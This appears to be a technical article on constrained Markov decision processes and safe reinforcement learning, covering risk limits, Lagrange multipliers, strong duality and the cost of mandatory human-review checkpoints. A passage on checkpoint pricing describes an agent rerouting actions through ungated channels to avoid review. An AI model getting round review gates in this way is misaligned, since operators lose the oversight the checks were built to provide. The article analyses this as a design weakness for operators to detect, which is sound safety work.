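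An agent that starts at y should choose b, because 10% is within the limit. If the agent starts before the coin toss, b brings the expected total to 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which exceeds the limit, so the agent has to plan to choose a. Once it reaches y, b would meet the limit from there and yield twice the reward, but if the agent switches, the policy as a whole breaks the limit. Re-solving partway through with the original limit can therefore leave some of the allowance unused, as in the first example, or exceed it.

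Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal later on if the limit is adjusted for the branches that did not happen:

limit in B = (τ − P(elsewhere) × expected cost elsewhere) / P(B)

In the first example this gives (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1, which permits the risk every time. In Haviv's example it gives (12.5% − 0.5 × 20%)/0.5 = 5%, which rules out b. This version of the formula works for long-run averages, where the first few steps don't matter. For totals, one must also subtract whatever part of the limit the agent has already used. Bellman's principle still holds, but for a problem whose limit changes along the way.

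The adjusted limit can be extremely loose in an unlikely branch. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. Without a win, prudent spending leads to being broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the adjusted limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2, or 1,020% of the time. Because this exceeds 100%, it doesn't restrict spending, and the optimal plan is to squander the winnings. An agent under a limit on expected accidents would be similarly unconstrained in any situation it almost never encounters, which seems a worse defect in a safety rule than the waste in the first example.

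It is debatable whether the limit in one branch should depend on another that the agent has already avoided. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what decisions can influence. In Haviv's example, the limit would then apply to the options at y and not to the region the agent cannot avoid, so the agent would choose b from either start. This suits a decision-maker who is responsible only for the consequences of its own choices, but it doesn't help an operator who has promised that the process will spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, since the actual figure is then 15%. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead measures risk in a way that is consistent over time, derives a "risk-to-go" to carry forward from step to step, and uses it to solve Haviv's example.

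### Limits on averages and limits on runs

Under the best plan in the coin example, half of all runs cost nothing and the other half cost 1, which is twice the limit. Stricter limits restrict the runs themselves:

| Limit on the total cost | What it requires here | Best plan in B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Average of at most 0.5 | Always take the risk | 5 |
| Chance | At most a 25% probability of exceeding 0.5 | Take the risk half the time | 2.5 |
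| Almost-sure | No possible run exceeds 0.5 | Never take the risk | 0 |

An anytime constraint is stricter than an almost-sure one because it limits the running total cost at every step, not just the total at the end. The two differ when costs can be negative. For example, a car that refuels at the end of its route may replace all the fuel it used over the trip but still run out on the way.

For processes without an end, the counterpart is a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan compared it with a limit on the expected average cost in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). The two constraints are equivalent for some classes of model, but in many others they allow different policies and have different optima. Ross and Varadarajan found that when the limit is on the expected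 average, there may be no stationary policy close to optimal. Under the sample-path constraint, nearly optimal stationary policies exist whenever the limit can be met and the agent can get from any state to any other. Their sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), extended this result to finite models in general.

Haviv recommended sample-path constraints because they avoid the conflict with Bellman's principle. But Chong and colleagues point out that Haviv's example has no solution under such a constraint, since half the runs enter the region with 20% bad states. A sample-path limit is also a weaker safety guarantee than it may sound, because it restricts only the long-run average. A thousand accidents in the first year leave that average at zero if none follow. Only an almost-sure or anytime limit restricts what can happen in a given period.

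### Computing policies without a coin

Finding the best deterministic policy is much harder computationally than finding the best randomised one. Suppose the dispatcher has 100 equally likely aisles, each with its own gain from driving fast and its own incident probability. If randomising is allowed, the dispatcher can rank the aisles by gain per expected incident and go fast in the best ones until the allowance runs out, randomising in at most one aisle. A deterministic policy requires choosing the best set of whole aisles whose incident probabilities fit within the allowance. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

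Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved hardness using another well-known problem, which asks whether a tour can visit every town on a map once and return home. In a simple construction that shows the connection, a deterministic stationary policy picks one road out of each town. If it returns home every k steps, its discounted number of visits home is 1/(1 − γ^k), which is larger for shorter loops. The constrained problem is to maximise this number without exceeding 1/(1 − γ^n), where n is the number of towns. A deterministic policy can reach the limit only if its loop includes all n towns, so solving the constrained problem settles whether such a tour exists.

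Hardness rules out a fast exact method for every case (unless P = NP), but not fast approximation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm for deterministic policies under a single expected, almost-sure or anytime limit. Its policy stays within the limit and comes as close to the best reward as the user likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy. The algorithm minimizes the constrained quantity among policies that achieve a given reward. This lets it round the reward targets to save time, which loses a little reward without breaking the limit.

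This approach does not extend to two limits, because even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. For limits other than expected ones, the problem is still NP-hard when the policy may randomise. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) therefore relaxed the limit slightly, and *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) does the same for a far wider class of problems. Its algorithm either reports correctly that no policy satisfies the limits or returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best one satisfying them and exceeds each limit by at most ε. It covers expected, chance and almost-sure limits, their anytime versions and combinations of different kinds. The 2025 paper gave the first polynomial-time guarantees for chance constraints and for deterministic policies under several expected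 limits.

The method resembles the adjusted limits of Chong and colleagues. The state includes a budget for the cost still to come. At each step the agent picks an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The immediate cost plus the probability-weighted average of those budgets must not exceed the current budget. In the coin example, the agent starts with 0.5 and assigns 0 to branch A and 1 to branch B. Dynamic programming works again because the state includes the budget. Choosing the budgets is a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by rounding.

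The effect of the tolerance ε depends on the type of limit. If an almost-sure limit allows two incidents per run, a tolerance of 0.5 changes nothing, because incidents come in whole numbers. The expected number of incidents can be fractional, so the same tolerance can let a policy exceed an expected limit. An operator who cannot accept any excess would have to set that limit lower and give up some reward.

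The guarantee also requires costs that are not too large and a fixed number of limits. If the number of limits grows with the problem, finding a policy that even approximately satisfies them is NP-hard. Even when the guarantee holds, polynomial running time can be too long to be practical. With m limits, H steps and S states, the bound on the running time grows as H^(6m+1) × S^(4m+2), which is more than 10^23 operations for one limit, 50 steps and 100 states.

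### Should a coin decide a safety question?

The main argument for the coin is that it gets more reward for the same expected harm. In the review example, the reward is 8.125 instead of 7. The coin also treats every job alike before the flip, since each has a 62.5% chance of review. Spot checks in factories and tax offices work in much the same way, and unpredictability is part of their purpose.

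McMahan argues for deterministic policies with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Other road users need to predict what the car will do, and predictable policies are easier to implement and to coordinate with one another. A randomized policy is also hard to justify after an incident, because the operator would have to explain that the agent had identified review as safer but skipped it because of a coin toss. The coin toss serves to use up the allowance, not to resolve doubt about which action is safer.

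This objection seems strongest where the harm falls on identifiable people, and weak where the consequence is fuel use or delay. But several methods can reduce or remove the randomness, with different tradeoffs.

Feinberg and Shwartz showed that with m limits on discounted totals, some optimal policy randomises at no more than m combinations of time and state, and is deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. A randomised stationary policy might instead keep randomising forever. For the robot that starts cool at time 0, one such optimal policy drives fast when the motor is hot at times 1 and 2, drives fast with probability 0.8 if the motor is hot at time 3, and slows down whenever it is hot after that. This policy earns the optimal 37.6 and randomises at most once per run.

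The robot can do nearly as well without a coin toss. If it drives fast with a hot motor only at times 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and otherwise slows down when the motor is hot, it stays just within the limit and earns 37.59. The best policy that uses neither the clock nor a coin toss earns only 36. So most of the apparent value of randomising here comes from treating the same state differently on different occasions, which a timetable also allows. An inspector could check the timetable in advance, but "slow down at time 3 but not at time 4" is no easier than a coin toss to justify to someone whose load the robot damaged.

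The review example has only one decision per episode, so a timetable would have to run across episodes. The agent could act directly on three of every eight jobs and submit the other five for review, for an average of exactly 0.05 incidents per job. But each direct job has an expected 0.10 incidents, twice the limit. The timetable therefore meets a limit on the average over episodes but breaks a limit on each episode's policy, whereas the coin meets both. Anyone who knows the timetable can also tell which jobs won't be reviewed.

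Adding detail to the state is often better than randomising the policy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, study models in which no single state ever has positive probability, such as when the state includes a continuous measurement. They prove that if the process also ends quickly enough under every policy, deterministic stationary policies can match any combination of expected totals that randomised ones achieve, because natural variation in the state replaces deliberate randomisation.

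If the measurement predicts risk, a deterministic rule can earn more than the coin. Suppose each job has a score, which is the known probability of an incident if the agent acts directly. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, and review reduces the probability by four fifths. The averages are still 0.10 and 0.02, so a coin that ignores the score still earns 8.125. An agent that submits every job with a score above about 0.12 for review can act directly on 61% of jobs, meet the same limit of 0.05 and earn 8.84. If the scores are accurate, it can also give a reason for each job it did not submit.

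## The price of a constraint and the Lagrange multiplier

In the review example, the best policy within the limit acts directly with probability 0.375 and earns 8.125 per episode. An agent without the limit earns 10, so the price of the limit is 1.875 per episode. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the rate at which this price changes with the limit.

### From a limit to a charge

The Lagrangian charges the agent λ for each unit of expected cost above the limit and credits it at the same rate for each unit below:

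L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ × (C(π) − τ), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λτ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the highest V(π) − λC(π). Finding it means solving an ordinary MDP in which each action earns r − λc, and dynamic programming can do that. Beutler and Ross worked with long-run averages, but their argument carries over to episodes. In the review example it gives:

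| λ | Best action | Reward | Expected incidents | Reward − λ × incidents | Highest Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Act directly | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | Act directly | 10 | 0.10 | 8 | 9 |
| 37.5 | Either, or any mixture | 7 to 10 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 6.25 | 8.125 |
| 60 | Submit for review | 7 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 8.8 |

As λ rises, the reward and the cost of the best policy both fall or stay the same. To see why, take two rates λ1 < λ2 and let V1, C1 and V2, C2 be the reward and cost of a best policy at each. Neither policy can beat the other at the other's own rate, so

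V1 − λ1 C1 ≥ V2 − λ1 C2  and  V2 − λ2 C2 ≥ V1 − λ2 C1

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ2 − λ1)(C1 − C2) ≥ 0, so C2 cannot exceed C1. The first inequality then gives V1 − V2 ≥ λ1(C1 − C2) ≥ 0.

This makes it easy to search for the right λ by raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Beutler and Ross take the λ at which the cost first comes within the limit. If that λ is 0, the limit doesn't bind and its price is zero. If no policy can meet the limit, no λ will bring the cost within it. In all other cases, the λ they take is the critical one, where the cost may jump from above the limit to below it, as it does here at λ = 37.5.

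The jump is a problem for anyone who sets a penalty by hand. In the example, a penalty of 37 per incident leads to 0.10 incidents, twice the limit, while a penalty of 38 leads the agent to submit everything and earn only 7. At 37.5, every mixture of the two policies scores the same. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) add in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem, because a weight has no simple relation to the resulting total cost.

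Language models trained under a cost limit have a smoother version of this problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers use people's judgements of answers to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then maximise expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm at or below τ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) treats this limit on expected harm as a relaxed version of the original aim of keeping the harm of the model's outputs under a threshold.

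The safe RLHF objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities, so a small change in λ changes the policy only slightly. If the review agent's objective included a similar penalty, of strength 1, for departing from a policy that picks each action half the time, λ = 43.9 would make the agent act directly with probability 0.375, with no tie to break. But λ in safe RLHF is an exchange rate between two learned scores, which is much harder to interpret than reward per incident.

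### Strong duality

For every λ, the last column of the table gives an upper bound on V_τ. A policy within the limit has C(π) − τ ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its value, and the highest Lagrangian over all policies is therefore at least V_τ. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

The λ that gives the lowest bound is also the one that brings the cost to the limit, τ. Beutler and Ross proved that, at almost every λ, the highest penalised reward falls as λ increases, at a rate equal to the cost C of the best policy for that λ. The bound is this reward plus λτ, so it changes at the rate τ − C. It falls while the best policy is over the limit and rises once the policy is under it.

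Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals V_τ, with no gap between them. In the example, both are 8.125. Another way to put it uses the form in which Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, write the constrained problem:

maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

If a policy exceeds the limit, the Lagrangian's minimum over λ is minus infinity, because λ can grow without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the minimum is V(π), at λ = 0. The constrained problem therefore takes the minimum over λ first and then the maximum over policies, while the dual problem reverses the order. Strong duality means that both orders give the same value.

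This isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy's probabilities. Paternain and colleagues proved it for discounted problems with continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every limit with slack. The second assumption is Slater's condition, which holds exactly when the Slater margin ρ is positive. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming duality gives the same result as long as a feasible policy exists, even one without slack.

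If the review agent could use only deterministic policies, its best value within the limit would fall to 7. The upper bounds would not change, because for each λ some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian. The lowest bound would therefore still be 8.125, which is 1.125 above the best value the agent could achieve.

A neural network also cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can approximate every policy closely. But small errors in the action probabilities can add up over a long run, so the paper's bound on the error in the occupation measure grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

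### Reading the price from a curve

V_τ never falls as the limit τ increases, because a looser limit never removes a policy. It is also concave in τ, so each further unit of allowance is worth no more than the one before. To show this, we can toss a fair coin before the episode starts to choose between the best policies for any two limits. The expected cost of this lottery is at most the average of the two limits, and its value is the average of the two values, so the best policy for the midpoint limit must do at least as well.

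With finitely many states and actions and one limit, the curve of optimal value against the limit consists of straight segments. Each deterministic policy is a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis, and the curve follows the upper edge of the convex hull of these points up to the highest one. Beyond that point the curve is flat, so loosening the limit further adds no value and the price of the constraint is zero.

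Along a sloping segment, the agent only has to adjust how it randomises. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for discounted costs. If one changes the odds in an optimal policy without introducing an action that the policy never used, the new policy is optimal for the limit it now meets, and the same multipliers still prove it. In the review example, a single formula covers every limit from 0.02 to 0.10:

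p = (τ − 0.02)/0.08  and  V_τ = 7 + 37.5 × (τ − 0.02)

The slope of this line is λ. In general, strong duality implies that no policy has a Lagrangian above V_τ at the optimal λ. For any policy that meets some other limit τ', it follows that

V(π) ≤ V_τ + λ × (C(π) − τ) ≤ V_τ + λ × (τ' − τ)

*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) gives this proof for episodes of H steps. Geometrically, a line of slope λ touches the curve at τ and never passes below it. Loosening the limit therefore raises the best value by at most λ per unit, and tightening it lowers the best value by at least λ per unit. Tercan and Ozay note that solving the problem at one limit thus bounds the best value at any other.

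In the dispatcher example, driving fast gains 40 per expected incident in aisle A and 10 in aisle B. The curve therefore rises with slope 40 until the limit reaches 0.05, then with slope 10 until it reaches 0.10, and is flat after that. At the corner at 0.05, every λ from 10 to 40 is an optimal multiplier. An operator whose solver returns 40 might expect to gain 0.4 by loosening the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, but the true gain is 0.1.

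The price of a limit is the height the curve still has to climb. One can calculate it by adding up λ over the allowance that the limit takes away:

- **Review:** 37.5 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1.875
- **Overheating robot:** 20 × (0.20 − 0.08) = 2.4
- **Dispatcher with a limit of 0.025:** 40 × 0.025 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5

In the dispatcher's case, multiplying the current λ of 40 by the whole missing allowance of 0.075 gives 3, twice the true price. This shortcut always gives an upper bound on the price because λ never rises as the limit loosens.

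### What a multiplier of 37.5 means

Review lowers reward by 3 units per job and prevents 0.08 incidents per job, so it loses 37.5 units of reward for each incident prevented. The multiplier is this figure, the harm per incident at which review breaks even. Review is worthwhile on every job if an incident does more harm than that, and on none if it does less.

An operator can compare this figure with a separate estimate of the harm. An operator who estimates the harm at 100 units per incident should consider a limit of 0.05 too loose and submit every job for review, while one who estimates it at 20 should submit none. The limit may still make sense if a law or contract fixes it, or if nobody can credibly estimate the harm. Even then, λ is the reward the operator gives up to prevent one more incident.

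The cost of preventing one more incident can differ greatly from the average cost per incident prevented. For the dispatcher with a limit of 0.025, preventing one more incident costs 40, while the average is 20 (a total price of 1.5 for 0.075 incidents prevented). Using the average would therefore understate the cost of further tightening by half.

Multipliers can also show when an operator has divided an allowance badly. If the dispatcher splits the allowance of 0.05 equally between the aisles, the multipliers are 40 for aisle A and 10 for aisle B. Because A's multiplier is higher, moving some of the allowance from B to A would raise the average gain without increasing expected incidents.

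### A bound from a safe baseline

One can bound λ without solving the constrained problem, given a baseline policy that satisfies the limit with slack. Write b for the baseline. Its Lagrangian at the optimal λ cannot exceed V_τ, so

V_τ ≥ V(b) + λ × (τ − C(b))

Rearranging gives the bound, which *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* proves for every optimal multiplier:

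λ ≤ (V_τ − V(b)) / (τ − C(b))

In the review example, the baseline that always submits earns 7 and has a slack of 0.03. The bound is (8.125 − 7)/0.03 = 37.5, which equals λ because the baseline lies on the same straight segment of the curve as the optimal policy. A poor baseline gives a much weaker bound. For the robot with the overheating motor, always driving slowly gives 17.6/0.08 = 220, while slowing down only when the motor is hot gives 1.6/0.08 = 20, the true multiplier.

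The formula contains V_τ, which is usually unknown, but any upper bound on it can replace it. Using the unconstrained optimum of 10 gives 3/0.03 = 100. If the agent knows only an initial margin d of 0.01, the bound rises to 300. Beutler and Ross's proof that λ is finite when some policy has slack uses essentially the same comparison, since a large enough multiplier makes the policy with slack better than any policy over the limit.

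With several limits, the same argument uses the baseline's smallest slack to bound the sum of the multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives this bound as 1/ρ, with rewards scaled so that values differ by at most 1. A small Slater margin therefore allows large multipliers but doesn't guarantee them, because V_τ − V(b) is also small if the safest policy is nearly the best one.

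An upper bound on λ is enough to design a penalty that works, as long as the penalty applies only to expected cost above the limit:

V(π) − M × max(0, C(π) − τ)

If M is larger than λ, no policy over the limit can beat V_τ on this measure. For example, with M = 100, always acting directly scores 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5, always submitting scores 7, and the optimal coin scores 8.125. With M = 20, which is below λ, always acting directly scores 9, the highest of the three. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* also covers nearly optimal policies. If M is at least 2λ and a policy scores within δ of V_τ, it exceeds the limit by at most 2δ/M, which is 0.01 incidents when M = 100 and δ = 0.5. However, dynamic programming cannot maximise this score directly, because the excess is not a sum of separate penalties for each step.

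The Slater margin also affects the cost of caution. Suppose an agent's estimate of its expected cost may be wrong by δ, so it plans for the stricter limit τ − δ. It can meet that limit with a lottery between the optimal policy and the baseline, giving the baseline a weight of δ divided by its slack. The most it has to give up is

(δ / slack) × (V_τ − V(b))

In the review example, an error of 0.01 reduces the value by one third of 1.125, or 0.375 per episode. With one tenth of the slack and the same difference in value, an agent would need an estimate ten times as accurate to keep the loss the same.

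Sampling errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the accuracy requires about a hundred times the data. Liu and colleagues prove bounds of this form for an agent that can query a simulator of the process. Their bound for strict compliance is 1/(ρ²(1 − γ)²) times their bound when small violations are allowed. They conjecture that the dependence on ρ is the best possible.

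### When no policy has slack

At a limit of 0.02 in the review example, the only feasible policy is to submit every job for review. It earns 7, so the price is 3. The curve is continuous up to this limit and ends there, because no choice of odds can bring the expected incidents below 0.02, and Zadorojniy and Shwartz's result applies only while the problem is feasible. Every λ of 37.5 or more is an optimal multiplier at this limit, since review is the best action for all of them. This is consistent with the bound, which becomes infinite when the slack is zero.

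With infinitely many actions, there may be no finite multiplier, as Beutler and Ross point out. Suppose an agent can choose any number a between 0 and 1, earning √a and causing a incidents on average, and the limit on expected incidents is zero. For any positive λ, the best choice is a = 1/(4λ²), or a = 1 if that exceeds 1, so the agent never chooses zero. The value curve is √τ, which becomes vertical at zero. Tightening the limit from 0.0001 to zero reduces earnings by 100 per incident prevented, and tightening it from 0.000001 to zero reduces them by 1,000 per incident prevented.

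The price itself can jump when someone corrects a number in the model. Suppose the limit is zero incidents, review prevents every incident, and the operator believes that acting directly never causes one. The agent can then act directly every time, and the price is 0. If the true probability is one in a million, any use of the direct action breaks the limit, so the agent must submit every job for review and the price rises to 3.

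Altman and Gaitsgory established conditions under which the optimal value and policy remain stable when costs, transition probabilities or the discount factor change. They also studied singular problems, in which both can jump. Shwartz and Altman (1991) had earlier shown how several sensitivity questions relate to a single generic linear program. In *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016) explain how a lack of slack can cause such a jump. Their form of Slater's condition requires a feasible solution in which every variable is positive. Writing the limit as an equation makes the unused allowance z one of those variables, so the condition fails if no policy has slack.

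In the zero-incident example, the equation for the limit is at first just z = 0, which does not restrict the direct action. After the correction it becomes

0.000001 × x_direct + z = 0

Neither variable can be negative, so x_direct must be zero, however small its coefficient. Avrachenkov and colleagues construct a second linear program that accounts for the direction of the change and bounds the optimal value from above as the change shrinks to zero. Here the bound is 7, the value after the jump.

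A limit of zero on expected incidents always has this weakness, because the expected number can't be negative, so no policy can have slack. The price of the rule may also depend on whether a probability is zero or one in a billion, which no amount of testing can determine. A small positive limit avoids the problem. With a limit of 0.001, the agent could always use a direct action that causes an incident one time in a million, and the price would be zero. If the probability were 0.002, the agent could act directly half the time, and the price would be 1.5.

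## Mandatory checkpoints as changes to the transition structure

An operator may want a person to review every job before the agent acts on it. One can model this by changing the process so that an unreviewed action cannot happen. This is simpler than setting a limit of zero on the expected number of unreviewed actions, which no policy can satisfy with slack.

### Building the gate

Suppose the agent has a finished proposal in state s, and action a carries it out. In the original model, taking a earns r(s, a) and leads to each next state s' with probability p(s' | s, a). To put a checkpoint before this action, the modeller adds a review state for the pair (s, a) and replaces the original transitions with one that leads to the review state with probability 1. If the reviewer approves, the agent earns r(s, a) and the process continues with the original probabilities. If the reviewer rejects,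 the process returns to s or moves to a state in which the agent has to revise its work.

The review state must record which proposal is under review, because the next state depends on it. If the verdict also depends on how many times the agent has submitted the same work, the state must include that count. If no such history is needed, each gated state-action pair adds one review state, so a model with 100 states and two gated actions in each grows to 300 states.

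If the reviewer approves each proposal with a fixed probability, the result is an ordinary MDP. No separate total has to stay under a limit, so dynamic programming can find an optimal deterministic policy, and the agent has no reason to change its plan if it solves the problem again halfway through.

### Gate, budget and penalty on the same jobs

The operator in the review example could make review mandatory, set a budget of 0.05 expected incidents per episode, or subtract a penalty from the reward for each incident. The rewards below exclude the penalty.

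| Rule | Best policy | Reward | Expected incidents | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Act directly | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Penalty of 37 per incident | Act directly | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.05 incidents | Submit 62.5% of jobs | 8.125 | 0.05 | 1.875 |
| Penalty of 38 per incident | Submit every job | 7 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Mandatory review | Submit every job | 7 | 0.02 | 3 |

Mandatory review is stricter than the budget here but equally efficient. It prevents another 0.03 incidents per episode at an additional cost of 1.125, which is 37.5 per incident prevented, the same rate as under the budget.

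A gate is wasteful if it is placed on the wrong jobs. Suppose half the jobs are payments and half are emails, and that acting without review causes an incident with probability 0.16 for a payment and 0.04 for an email. Review still costs 3 and removes four fifths of the risk. A gate on emails alone costs an average of 1.5 per job and prevents 0.016 incidents per job. Reviewing a quarter of the payments instead would prevent the same number at an average cost of 0.375. A gate on payments alone also costs 1.5 but prevents 0.064 incidents per job, and no policy can prevent that many for less.

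The rules also fail in different ways when the model is wrong. If acting directly actually causes an incident 20% of the time, an agent that still submits 62.5% of its jobs for review causes 0.0875 expected incidents, well over the budget. Under mandatory review, the figure stays at 0.02. If instead the reviewer is worse than the operator believed, and reviewed jobs cause an incident 6% of the time, expected incidents under mandatory review triple even though the agent complies perfectly. An operator with a budget of 0.05 and the correct figures would at least discover that no policy can meet that budget.

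### What a neutral check costs

Take a check that costs c, always ends in approval and takes no time. Let N(π) be the expected number of checks per episode under policy π. With the gate in place, the policy earns V(π) − c × N(π), so

price = V_max − max over π of [ V(π) − c × N(π) ]

Write π_old for the best policy before the gate and N_min for the fewest expected checks that any policy can make. The agent can always keep π_old and pay for its checks, so the price is at most c × N(π_old). In the other direction, no policy earns more than V_max before paying for checks, and every policy pays for at least N_min of them. Therefore

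c × N_min ≤ price ≤ c × N(π_old)

If π_new is the best policy with the gate in place, the same reasoning gives a tighter lower bound of c × N(π_new). An operator who multiplies the cost of a check by the traffic from before the gate was added will therefore tend to overestimate the price. Adding up the cost of the checks made after the agent has adapted will tend to underestimate it, because that sum leaves out the reward the agent gave up to avoid checks.

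These figures can differ widely when an agent batches its actions. For example, an agent might publish ten changes to a website in each episode, one at a time, until a new rule requires a check costing 1 before each publication. The agent can instead publish all ten changes together after a single check, but the delay reduces their total value by 4. Continuing as before costs 10 and batching costs 4 + 1 = 5, so the price is 5. The forecast from old traffic is 10, and after the change the operator records only 1 in spending on checks. If a check costs 0.3, continuing as before costs 3 and batching costs 4.3, so the agent keeps its old policy and the price is 3, which equals the upper bound.

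The charge c works exactly like a Lagrange multiplier on the number of checks. As c rises, the best policy makes fewer checks or the same number, so doubling c at most doubles the price. But with batching, a constant c is doubtful, since ten changes at once probably take longer to review than one.

Rerouting lowers the price too. If the gate covers outgoing emails, the agent might put the same message in a document it shares with the customer. When every job has an ungated route like this, N_min is zero and so is the lower bound. A low price may therefore mean that the gate is easy to get around, and the operator should check which routes the agent used before concluding that the checkpoint imposes little burden.

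A mandatory checkpoint may barely reduce performance if the rule doesn't set how often it must be visited. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that must visit a target region infinitely often with probability one while maximising reward per unit of cost. If the robot can get from any state to any other, it can follow the best policy without the rule and, with a small probability δ at each step, follow a second policy that keeps visiting every state. Reducing δ makes the loss arbitrarily small. The robot can also satisfy the rule with no long-run loss by visiting the region less and less often. A regulation that requires human review "on a continuing basis" without setting a frequency would have the same defect. The gate avoids it by tying each review to a particular action.

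### Overrides in place of approval

A bound that resembles c × N(π_old) had already appeared in work on safe learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) trained agents with SAILR, a method in which an automatic rule overrides dangerous actions. The rule compares two estimated discounted probabilities that the process becomes unsafe: one if the agent takes a proposed action and a known backup policy then takes over, and one if the backup policy acts at once. If the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes control.

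The learning algorithm's training data instead records the overridden action as leading to an absorbing state, which the process can never leave, with a reward of −1. Like the checkpoint, this construction replaces a transition and produces an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm applies. But a job that passes human review continues, whereas the absorbing state ends the process.

Wagener and colleagues proved that the learned policy earns at most

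2P/(1 − γ) + ε

less than any chosen comparison policy. P is the discounted probability that the rule would override the comparison policy at some point, and ε is the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible in the modified MDP. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a run is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). Roughly speaking, an override can cost the comparison policy no more than this plus the penalty of 1. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100. Once P reaches one half, the bound is 100 or more and excludes nothing.

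The learned policy is also about as safe as the backup policy, even after the designers switch off the overrides. If the risk estimates never understate the danger, the additional probability of becoming unsafe is at most η/(1 − γ) + ε. This bound is useful only when the threshold η is very small, since with γ = 0.99, η = 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the bound. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR performed competitively and had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard methods.

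In the review example, with review as the backup, acting directly raises the incident probability by 0.08. Any threshold below 0.08 would override every direct action, and the agent would learn to submit everything, just as it does under the gate. If risk varied from job to job, SAILR would let harmless jobs skip unnecessary review, but it would also let through any dangerous job that the risk estimate missed, even if a human reviewer might have caught it.

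### Checks on a timetable

A check can also come at a set time, whatever the agent is doing. *Planning under periodic observations* (Rossi and Shell, 2022) models a planetary rover that learns its exact position only when a satellite passes overhead, once every κ steps. At each pass, the rover chooses a sequence of κ actions to follow until the next pass. Treating each sequence as a single action gives an ordinary MDP, but the number of actions grows exponentially with κ. Five basic actions and a period of six steps give 15,625 sequences.

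They proved that an extra check-in never lowers the value the rover can achieve, because the rover can ignore the new information and finish its planned sequence. But shortening the period between check-ins can lower it. Going from a period of three steps to two adds check-ins at steps 2, 4 and 8 but removes the ones at steps 3 and 9, which may be the ones the rover needs.

*Optimizing pre-scheduled, intermittently-observed MDPs* (Zhong, Rossi and Shell, 2023) extends the model to irregular timetables that the operator announces in advance, and shows that each timetable has an optimal deterministic policy. Its main example is a robot in a corridor with a series of walls. Each time the robot moves forward, it has a 5% chance of drifting to each side. A move costs 1 and a collision costs 300,000, so it helps for the robot to learn its position just before each wall. If it arrives before the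 next check-in, it waits, which delays the reward at the goal. When the first stretches of corridor are two steps long and the rest are three, check-ins after 2, 2, 3, 3, 3… steps get the robot to the goal at a lower cost and with fewer check-ins than a constant two or a constant three.

Good timetables are slow to find. With four possible gaps between check-ins, an exhaustive search took 66 seconds for timetables with up to four entries, after which the last gap repeats, and 15 hours for those with up to nine. Zhong and colleagues therefore discard unpromising timetables while building them, which in their tests saved most of the search time with little loss of quality.

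An additional check-in cannot hurt in these models because it only informs the robot, but an additional approval can, since the agent has to wait for it and cannot decline it. The lesson about timing still applies, so an agent that finishes a piece of work every three days may do better with a review every three days than every two.

### Delay

Even if a review has no direct cost, it takes time, and under discounting the delay reduces the value of everything that comes after it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a ten-step review leaves 0.99^10, or 90.4%, of the later value, and three such reviews in a row leave 74%. The three reviews therefore reduce the value of later work by 26 if it is worth 100, but by only 0.26 if it is worth 1. Delay acts like a check whose cost c is proportional to the value of what is still to come.

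The bounds on the price have a counterpart here. Let each review take D steps, let all rewards be non-negative and come only after at least one review, and let the old best policy pass at most n gates in any run. Then

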